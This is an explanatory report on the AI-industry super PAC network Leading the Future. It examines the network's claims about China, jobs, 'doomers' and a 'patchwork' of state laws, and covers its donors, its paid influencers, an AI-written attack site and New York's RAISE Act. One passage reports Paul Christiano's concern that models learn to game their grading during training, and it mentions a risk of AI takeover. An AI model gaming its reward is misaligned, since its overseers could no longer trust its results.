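# How Leading the Future argues against AI safety regulation: China, jobs, "doomers" and the "patchwork"

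## Who speaks for Leading the Future, and what did it say at its launch?

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups that works to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry and defeat those who are not. Technology investors and executives launched it in August 2025, a little over a year before the November 2026 midterm elections for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Much of the argument around it concerns AI safety regulation, meaning laws that, for instance, require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans or report serious incidents to the government. The best-known American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

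The network's leaders and backers repeatedly make four claims. They say that America is in a race with China and could lose it, and that AI will bring work and prosperity to Americans. They describe the people who want to slow AI down as a powerful lobby of "doomers", a disparaging word for those who expect AI to cause catastrophe. They also call differing state AI laws a "patchwork" and say Congress should replace it with one national set of rules.

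### The groups and the people who run them

The network includes different kinds of groups because American election law sets different rules for each. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) says that a super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Critics call such spending "dark money".

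Leading the Future is the central super PAC, and the name is also used loosely for the whole operation. Citation Needed, a newsletter that follows technology money in politics, lists three affiliates. Think Big is a super PAC for Democratic races, American Mission is a super PAC for Republican races, and Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) group that runs advertisements about policy.

Two political consultants, one from each party, lead the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. Nathan Leamer is executive director of Build American AI and usually speaks for its issue campaigns.

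### Money pledged and money received

The network has announced much larger sums than appear in its filings. At its launch it claimed more than $100 million in commitments, and it later said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The central super PAC had reported receipts of $75.8 million through June 30, 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Unpaid pledges may account for part of the gap. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI or to state committees, which the super PAC's federal report would not cover.

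Four people gave $75 million of the $75.8 million. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On these figures, everyone else combined gave less than $1 million, including the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, whom the network also advertised as backers at its launch.

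The super PAC then reported no new donations for July to September 2026, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in mid-October in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also reported that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, had said Conway regretted giving at all. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to trace that decision to pressure from employees. Fearn reported that seven of those employees had already given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules.

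Estimates of how much money the network had left before the election vary. Hashim and Irwin put its cash at over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis the news site The Intercept published two weeks later, puts the figure at $34 million. The two counts may cover different committees. The Intercept's analysis also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has complained to the Federal Election Commission that payments through such companies evade the disclosure rules.

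### OpenAI's link to the network

OpenAI's fullest response to questions about Brockman's gifts is its June 1 post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct the network's activities "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it.

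Four weeks earlier, Leamer had given a different account. In a May 3 text message, which Transformer published, he wrote that "four separate entities" funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how the leaders divided the work, he said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. The two run the super PAC that pays for his group.

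Both organizations contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told Transformer that no part of it had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Public records cannot settle whether OpenAI funded Build American AI, because the nonprofit does not have to list its donors. Leamer runs the group and had no evident reason to invent a funder. But he may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose money could have reached the nonprofit through the super PAC. That would explain the first message, but it is a weaker explanation for the second, in which the funders "have a say".

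OpenAI's denial is also more convincing about money than about advice. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, advised on creating the super PACs and the nonprofit. The company says that the founders consulted him at the start and that he has no involvement now. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied it when asked. Yet a company spokesperson had said that OpenAI gave the network no "funding or any support", which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's advice unless he, too, was acting privately.

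Transformer found a further hint in the timing of policy changes, as Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, soon after OpenAI did. This is weak evidence of control, since a political group may follow a donor's company or public opinion without being told to. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz have also given the super PAC twice as much as the Brockmans have, and another group backed by that firm opposed the same bill.

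### The press release and the joint statement

The network launched on August 25, 2025, with a press release consisting mostly of promises and a combative joint statement from Moffatt and Vlasto to the *Wall Street Journal*. Georgia CEO, a business news site, reprinted the full release as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

The release begins with "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", but its list of supporters includes one AI company, Perplexity, alongside investors and the Brockmans. The network's mission is to make sure that America "leads the world in AI innovation, development, and governance". By including governance, the network accepted that there would be some rules, but it did not describe them. The words "safety", "risk" and "regulation" do not appear in the release. The closest thing to a test for bad policy is the network's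 promise to oppose efforts "unduly constraining or delaying AI development", and it did not define "unduly".

In the release, Leading the Future promises policy that brings "broad economic growth for working people". In support, it cites figures on use and investment: millions of developers building AI tools, hundreds of millions of people using them each week, and hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into infrastructure. It says AI lets people work more efficiently and spend their time on "higher-value tasks". The release contains no employment forecast and does not mention people whose tasks AI might take over altogether.

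The network mentioned China once at its launch, when it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or make AI's benefits harder to deliver, "and those who support that agenda". The last phrase extends the opposition from policies to their supporters, which makes it a warning to politicians. It also treats all these policies as one "agenda", so a legislator whose bill only annoys developers is grouped with supporters of policies that would help China dominate AI.

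Leading the Future said at its launch that its super PACs would spend in primaries and general elections, while its nonprofit side would grade legislators on scorecards and respond to "misinformation and anti-innovation narratives". Work would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York adopted the RAISE Act, and California adopted SB 53.

Moffatt and Vlasto were blunter with the *Journal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, and SiliconANGLE's report quote their remarks.

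They began by describing their opponents as "a vast force out there" but named nobody. The industry did have opponents. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had publicly warned about more powerful AI, and senators of both parties had just helped defeat a ban on state AI laws. But these opponents were scattered and had different aims, and the main rival super PAC network was founded only months later, in response to Leading the Future.

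They went on to say that this force wants to "slow down AI deployment". Some critics of the industry do want that, but a law that makes a developer publish a safety plan need not delay a product, and the statement does not distinguish between supporting such a law and wanting to slow deployment. They also said that these opponents are looking to "prevent the American worker from benefiting" from American leadership in "global innovation and job creation". This accuses the opponents of intending workers to lose out. The milder claim that workers would suffer as a side effect of safety laws would be easier to defend.

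Last, Moffatt and Vlasto said the force wants to "erect a patchwork of regulation". The verb "erect" again implies a plan. State laws usually differ because fifty legislatures act separately and Congress has not acted, which is a real complaint about American lawmaking but hardly evidence of a plan. Moffatt and Vlasto closed by calling their network "the counterforce".

Neither text contains all four claims. The release covers China and workers, while the joint statement covers workers, the vast force and the patchwork. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, linked China and jobs in his own post. CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* quotes his promise that AI will "create new jobs" and his warning that "this is also a race with China". He wrote that with the wrong policies, America risked giving up its economic strength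 and national security.

In sum, Leading the Future argued at its launch that opponents of AI press for state laws, and that complying with all these different laws slows American developers. It argued that this slowdown would lose the country ground to China, along with the jobs that come with leadership. Each step depends on the one before it. If a given safety law places little burden on developers, the argument is no reason to fear that law, however serious the competition with China may be. And if faster deployment removes more jobs than it creates, leading in AI would not by itself help American workers. The launch texts offer no evidence on either point.

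Two familiar parts of the network's message became clear later. The word "doomer" appears in neither text, though SiliconANGLE used it, in quotation marks, for the voices the network meant to counter, and reported that the network favored "sensible guardrails". The release also doesn't mention a uniform federal law. The network made that demand explicit in November 2025, when it began a $10 million campaign for Congress to override state AI laws, as reported in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). At the time, Leamer spoke of "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach.

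### Fairshake, the moratorium and David Sacks

Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the model as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman.

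Earlier in 2025, the House had passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main budget law, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Senate removed it after objections from both parties. When Leading the Future complained of a patchwork in August, states were therefore still free to pass their own AI laws, and the industry had just lost its best chance to stop them.

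The White House was already using much of this language. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had criticized "AI doomers" and said the private sector would carry America to victory over China. The *Journal* reported that the network's positions would mostly match his.

### Public First Action, the rival

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the opposing network later in 2025. It centers on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group whose allied super PACs support Democratic candidates (Jobs and Democracy), Republican candidates (Defending Our Values) and both (Public First).

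Its best-known funder is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and Sledge reported that none of it could go to elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, since money for a group's policy work can free other donations for campaigning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

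Public First Action, the rival nonprofit, announced that it had raised $80 million through June 2026. It does not publish its donors, and the Anthropic gift is public because Anthropic disclosed it. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies have also given. Public First Action is therefore no more open about its donors than Build American AI, and it is also backed by a company whose business the rules would affect.

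The two networks differ on what Washington should do. Public First Action wants developers of advanced AI to disclose more about their safety practices, and it opposes federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Its own China policy is to restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips.

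## Would safety laws cost America the race with China, and jobs with it?

Leading the Future issued press releases with its warnings about China and its promises about jobs, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, paid social media influencers to spread them. The nonprofit later announced a campaign to promote data centers in states where they had become unpopular.

### Paid posts about China

Taylor Lorenz reported on the influencer campaign in the magazine WIRED in May 2026. A group that campaigns against the large technology companies reprinted much of the account in a press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). (OpenAI denies funding the network.)

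The early posts were mild. In April, Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, told her Instagram followers how AI helped her stay organized and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson, a motherhood influencer with 412,000 followers, called for investment in American AI so that the country would lead in "AI innovation and job creation". Both women labeled the posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI as the sponsor.

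The next round was about China. SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, invited Lorenz herself to take part, and other creators confirmed receiving similar invitations. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to say "why beating China is so important". In the sample script, which ends with "I'm Team USA!!!", the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. The speaker worries that a Chinese victory would expose the family's private information, including the children's, and send American work abroad.

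Build American AI had begun with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family. Its briefing document said it now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. The network presumably saw less need to persuade conservatives, who were already hearing about the race with China from the White House.

Lorenz noted that other well-funded political groups also pay influencers. But viewers who saw the word "advertisement" on these posts still could not tell that a political group funded by AI investors had paid for them. The script also had the speaker describe a personal discovery. Viewers therefore lacked an obvious reason to check the claims about China, though none of this makes those claims false.

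Moffatt and Vlasto made the same connection under their own names. After the network's filings for the first quarter of 2026, they said they would judge candidates on their commitment to a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Their launch release had not used the word "safety".

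### The data center campaign

On August 31, 2026, Build American AI announced that it would spend millions of dollars defending data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group also created another super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose candidates on the issue.

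Its message was that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Texas is the surprising choice, because its governor, Greg Abbott, had told data center companies to pay for their own infrastructure and had paused new grid connections until an audit was finished. Build American AI praised the infrastructure policy as the right balance.

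So the network can accept a state rule that costs AI companies money, at least when voters are angry enough. A pause in grid connections delays AI development far more directly than requiring companies to publish a safety plan. Recommending Texas therefore seems inconsistent with the claim that any delay hands the race to China.

### What the China argument needs

For the race with China to be a reason to reject AI safety laws, five things have to be true:

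1. There is a race, and a country can win it.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Safety laws slow American developers by an amount that matters.
4. Chinese developers carry no similar burden.
5. Losing would cost Americans security and work.

The network has mostly asserted the first and last of these claims, but the case against safety laws depends at least as much on the two in between, which concern regulation.

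### What winning would mean

People who talk about the race disagree about what would end it. In a podcast quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said he would define winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", which would make the race a contest for customers. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) attributes an older idea to the Biden administration's export policy. In that view, the race resembles the one for the atomic bomb, and whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will hold supreme power. The project rejects that view and says the race has no defined finish line.

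If America and China are competing for customers, delaying one model by a few weeks would rarely decide who wins, because buyers choose again with each release. Some buyers may also prefer a supplier that has to report its accidents. A few weeks could matter much more if the two countries are racing to build superintelligence.

The Internet Governance Project is too quick to dismiss that second kind of race. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the group's index of AI capabilities, above what the earlier trend predicted. They added that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, though one score cannot show that this has happened. If AI does accelerate its own development, a small lead could quickly become a large one. But the leading developer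 would then also be hurrying to build something unusually dangerous, which is when people most want safety checks. If the network uses this scenario to argue for urgency, it has to address the danger as well.

### How far ahead American developers are

The best evidence supports the network's claim that the lead is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

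The measure has some quirks. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and the gap grew only because another 29 days passed. Raschka also pointed out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American companies release models on their own schedules, so the three-month gap between public products may differ from the gap between laboratories. The measure also compares open models with closed ones, which amounts to comparing China with the United States only because the best open model happens to be Chinese and the best closed one American.

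The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the newest leading American models. They warned that some scores came from only a few tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag of open models at about four months, which falls between these estimates.

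Americans have a much larger lead in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans despite this handicap. That could mean their position is fragile, or that extra computing power gives less of a lead than Feith supposes.

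### Whether safety laws slow developers down

If a safety law delayed every major American release by a week, it would use up about 7.5% of the 93-day lead that Raschka estimates. To erase the lead, the law would have to hold every leading American developer back by around three months while the Chinese developers kept going. The network has published no estimate of the delay it expects from California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

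The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fuller case for worrying in its July 2025 article *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. More than 1,000 state and local AI measures were pending at the time, about 240 of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. A survey of state proposals had found 57 definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence". The institute also quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who said when he signed his state's AI law that it would "create a complex compliance regime".

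Polis's admission is good evidence about Colorado's law, but that law targets discrimination by AI systems that make decisions about people, so the admission is poor evidence about laws on the safety of the most advanced models. R Street mostly deals with those safety laws by calling the concerns behind them "amorphous". A count of pending bills also overstates the burden, since many bills never pass and some have little to do with developers. R Street does not say how many days any of these bills would delay a company competing with China, or how much money they would cost it.

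Opponents of the moratorium on state laws were no more exact about the cost of regulation. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a letter by state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, called the cost "trivial for trillion dollar companies". It criticized supporters of the moratorium for not estimating the cost, but gave no estimate either. The letter is probably right about the largest companies, at least for laws that mainly require disclosure. American models kept setting records after California adopted SB 53 in 2025, though nobody can know how fast they would have improved without it.

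Dorsey (2025) also argued, in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that regulation would help America win. She accepted that the country is in a race and said the winner will be whoever gets people to use AI. China can order its citizens to adopt the technology, while the United States has to persuade them. She cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more helpful than harmful, and in which about three in four respondents said safeguards such as regulation would make them more willing to trust AI.

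What people say about trust in a survey may not predict what they do at work, and American businesses have been adopting AI without a federal safety law. Still, Dorsey shows that wanting to beat China does not settle whether to regulate AI. Her remedy is also fairly close to the network's. She would let Congress override conflicting state laws once it had passed federal standards, but she objects to overriding them before then.

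### China's own rules

Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that China has "far more national regulation around AI than the US does" and has been catching up anyway. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, impose duties that no American federal law does. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment, file details of its algorithms with the government, and keep out content that the state forbids.

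These rules are aimed more at censorship than at preventing catastrophe, and they do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory may therefore face little delay in training a model but considerable delay before launching it in China. It is wrong to say that Chinese developers work without regulation, but the rules do not show that their burden equals the American one, and the legislators' letter does not compare the two.

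### What Americans would lose

The influencer script warned parents that China could get their children's data. A Chinese company's access to an American family's data depends mainly on which apps the family uses, who buys and sells the data, and how well those who hold it protect it. America could have the world's best AI model without changing any of this.

Cyberattacks are a better reason for concern, and they can happen while America is still ahead. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues described, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack users who had not yet received them. It broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help, though the researchers could not repeat the result with the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best American models, but anyone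 can download it, including criminals with no connection to the Chinese government. A longer American lead would therefore protect Firefox users only if defenders used the extra time to fix their software.

### The missing policy on chips

Export controls are the American policy aimed most directly at China's progress. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), sent to Congress during work on the annual defense bill, credits the controls with limiting Chinese laboratories. It also warns that China is getting around them by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and copying the abilities of American models. *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter on the same bill from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites reporting that Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model in Raschka's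 comparison, was trained on restricted Nvidia chips. If that reporting is correct, a gap in enforcement helped produce one of the models now cited as proof that China is close behind.

*Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) argued that sweeping new controls could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and favored targeted enforcement. But *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argued that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that members of both parties were asking for tighter limits by late November, and that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

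Leading the Future appears to have taken no public position in this dispute, while its rival, Public First Action, supports chip controls. A political group may choose its issues, and this one formed to fight over domestic regulation. But it has told voters that beating China is urgent, and it has used that urgency to argue against laws whose effect on the race nobody has measured. In the opinion article *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, Leamer urged policymakers to look past "the veneer of national security analysis" and ask whose interests it serves. Readers can fairly ask the same about Leading the Future's China argument, which seems to cover only the rules its donors dislike.

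### Four different claims about jobs

The network's promise of "American jobs" can mean construction work, jobs at new companies, or jobs that would otherwise go to China. These gains have to be weighed against the work that AI takes over.

Construction is the strongest part of the promise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported Goldman Sachs economists' estimate that data centers had pushed employment in the relevant building trades 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. The estimate had been 212,000 in an article six months earlier. In November 2026, total American payrolls fell by 6,000, but specialist contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs. Much of this work ends when the building is finished, however. A law about safety plans doesn't stop construction, and the most visible threat to the work is local opposition. Cameron, in *AI Layoff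 Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, cited a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development.

The evidence on new companies is thin. R Street warned that "Little Tech" would struggle with contradictory state rules, but it did not estimate how many firms would fail to start or how many people they would have hired.

The claim about jobs lost to China is harder to assess. If Chinese companies won customers from American ones, some well-paid jobs in the American AI industry would probably be lost. But the influencer script was aimed at ordinary families, most of whom don't work in that industry. If a marketing department replaces a copywriter with AI, the same job is lost whether the model is American or Chinese.

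That leaves displacement. The same Goldman economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It is tempting to subtract these from the 319,000 construction jobs and announce that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The answer would be meaningless, for several reasons:

- The layoff figure adds up announcements over three and a half years. The construction figure estimates how far employment stands above a trend, from a different starting date.
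- The layoff count includes only cuts for which a company named AI as the reason. It misses the vacancy that a company never advertises and the team that shrinks as people leave. It may also include cuts that the company would have made anyway.
- Some of the people laid off have since found work, and some of the construction workers would have had other jobs.
- Neither figure covers the rest of the economy, such as jobs in chip factories or at firms that grew because they used AI well.

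The subtraction suggests a gain, but Goldman's separate model of AI's net effect on jobs within the industries it touches most showed a loss of about 11,000 a month as of June.

The data do not point to mass unemployment so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that layoffs stood at 1% of payrolls in September and new claims for unemployment benefits were near record lows. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. Workers have felt the change mainly as slow hiring, which hurts people looking for a first job more than those already employed.

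Goldman expects AI's effect on jobs to worsen. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, assuming it raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He also found that companies had historically automated routine jobs during recessions, when they were already cutting costs. A calm labor market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the next downturn. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more skeptical and expects people to spend more of their time checking and supervising AI's work, much as builders came to operate cranes instead of carrying steel.

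Neither forecast gives much support to Leading the Future's argument about jobs. If Briggs is right, rapid deployment will disrupt many people's work, which the network's advertising leaves out. Narayanan predicts that people will keep their jobs largely because someone has to check what AI does, and a law requiring developers to report serious failures would help them check it.

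## Are its opponents "doomers", and do state laws form a "patchwork" that hurts startups?

People who want AI developers to report serious failures hold very different views of the technology. Some think it may kill everyone, while others mainly want companies to keep the safety promises they have already made. The network's spokesman has called its opponents "doomers", and its leaders have attacked the state laws that many of those opponents support.

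### How "doomer" entered the argument

"Doomer" was internet slang for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilization, and later became an insult in arguments about AI. On November 10, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that White House adviser David Sacks blamed AI's unpopularity on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The network's leaders were slower to use the word "doomer" in public. At the launch in August 2025, a reporter brought it up, and it isn't in the remarks CNBC quoted from their November statement against the New York legislator Alex Bores. The clear example is from May 2026, when the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to WIRED's report on its paid influencers with a remark about "dark money doomer groups". "Dark money" is a fair description of Public First Action, but it applies equally to Build American AI.

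The word "doomer" also appears on anonymous X accounts. In June 2026 Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several "sock puppets", accounts that hide who is behind them, Transformer reported. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, had linked Build American AI to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. QuitGPT's campaign page against the network, *Bleeding the Future*, alleges that one account, "Jonathan Doomer", called for political violence to discredit activists. Transformer's report does not name the accounts, so it does not confirm that allegation.

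### Christiano, Anthropic and Bores

Some critics of the industry do expect catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia). Two months earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade (Tharp 2026, *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*). Both men are doomers if the word means people who predict disaster, but that doesn't make them wrong. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. To answer him, the network would have to argue that developers can catch or prevent this.

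The word "doomer" fits Anthropic badly. The company builds some of the most capable models in the world, and Coxon accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that both companies are preparing stock offerings that could be among the largest ever, and that Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million by October, double its gift in February. A skeptic could suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, but that would be a charge of self-interest, which is nearly the opposite of calling the company a doomer.

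The "doomer" label fits Bores even worse. He has a master's degree in computer science, worked at Palantir and other technology companies, and told CNBC he was "very bullish on the power of AI". He does fear that a model able to help cure diseases could also help someone build a biological weapon. But his argument for regulation in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* is mostly about competition, and a person can accept it without expecting AI to end the world. If one company tests a model for six months and a rival tests for three and launches first, the careful company loses customers and cuts its own testing next time. A legal minimum would stop this decline in testing.

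His evidence that such rules do no harm is weaker. He points out that Wall Street did not leave New York after the state imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial companies in 2017, but banks have more reasons to be in New York than AI developers do.

### The Wire by Acutus

The network is connected to attacks on AI critics by more than a spokesman's choice of words. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or reporters. Calvin passed the request to Johnston, who writes for the Midas Project's publication Model Republic.

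In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was probably software. He ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". Editing records showed that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site had published them all.

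About 15% of the articles concerned AI. They criticized Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and grassroots organizers for violence against OpenAI. One article attacked John Sherman, a podcaster who campaigns on AI safety, for saying people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. It named the clients of his unrelated video business and said Acutus had asked them whether they would keep working with him.

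Johnston connected the site to Leading the Future indirectly. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists Moffatt's consulting firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* rightly called this "not a smoking gun", since a firm can work for one client without involving another.

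The network replied that it had not known about Acutus, that a third-party vendor "used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. This confirmed something Johnston had not proved, that someone working for the network had used the site. Nobody has shown that Moffatt or Vlasto ordered this or knew about it. The effect on public opinion was probably tiny. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found that Acutus had almost no readers and had published nothing new since the exposé.

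### The statement against Alex Bores

Moffatt and Vlasto made their most detailed attack on a particular safety law against New York's RAISE Act. It came on November 17, 2025, when they announced that they would spend millions of dollars against the act's sponsor, Bores, who was running for Congress. The legislature had passed the act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it.

Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act*, which carries CNBC's report, quotes the statement. The two men accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country. They called the bill a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow America down and help China win.

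The law differs a good deal from the bill they were attacking because Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors. Newsio describes the version the legislature passed. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the final version. The deadline and fines in the right-hand column are those Hochul announced when she signed it.

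| | As passed, June 2025 | As signed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models | Strictest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Publish one and keep to it |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
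| Serious incidents | Disclose; within 72 hours if, for example, someone steals a model | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Moffatt and Vlasto had some basis for the word "handcuff" when they used it. The bill then banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could not know in advance what risk a court would consider unreasonable. Bores defended the ban by comparison with tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes they knew caused cancer. Hochul removed the ban, and the law now mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

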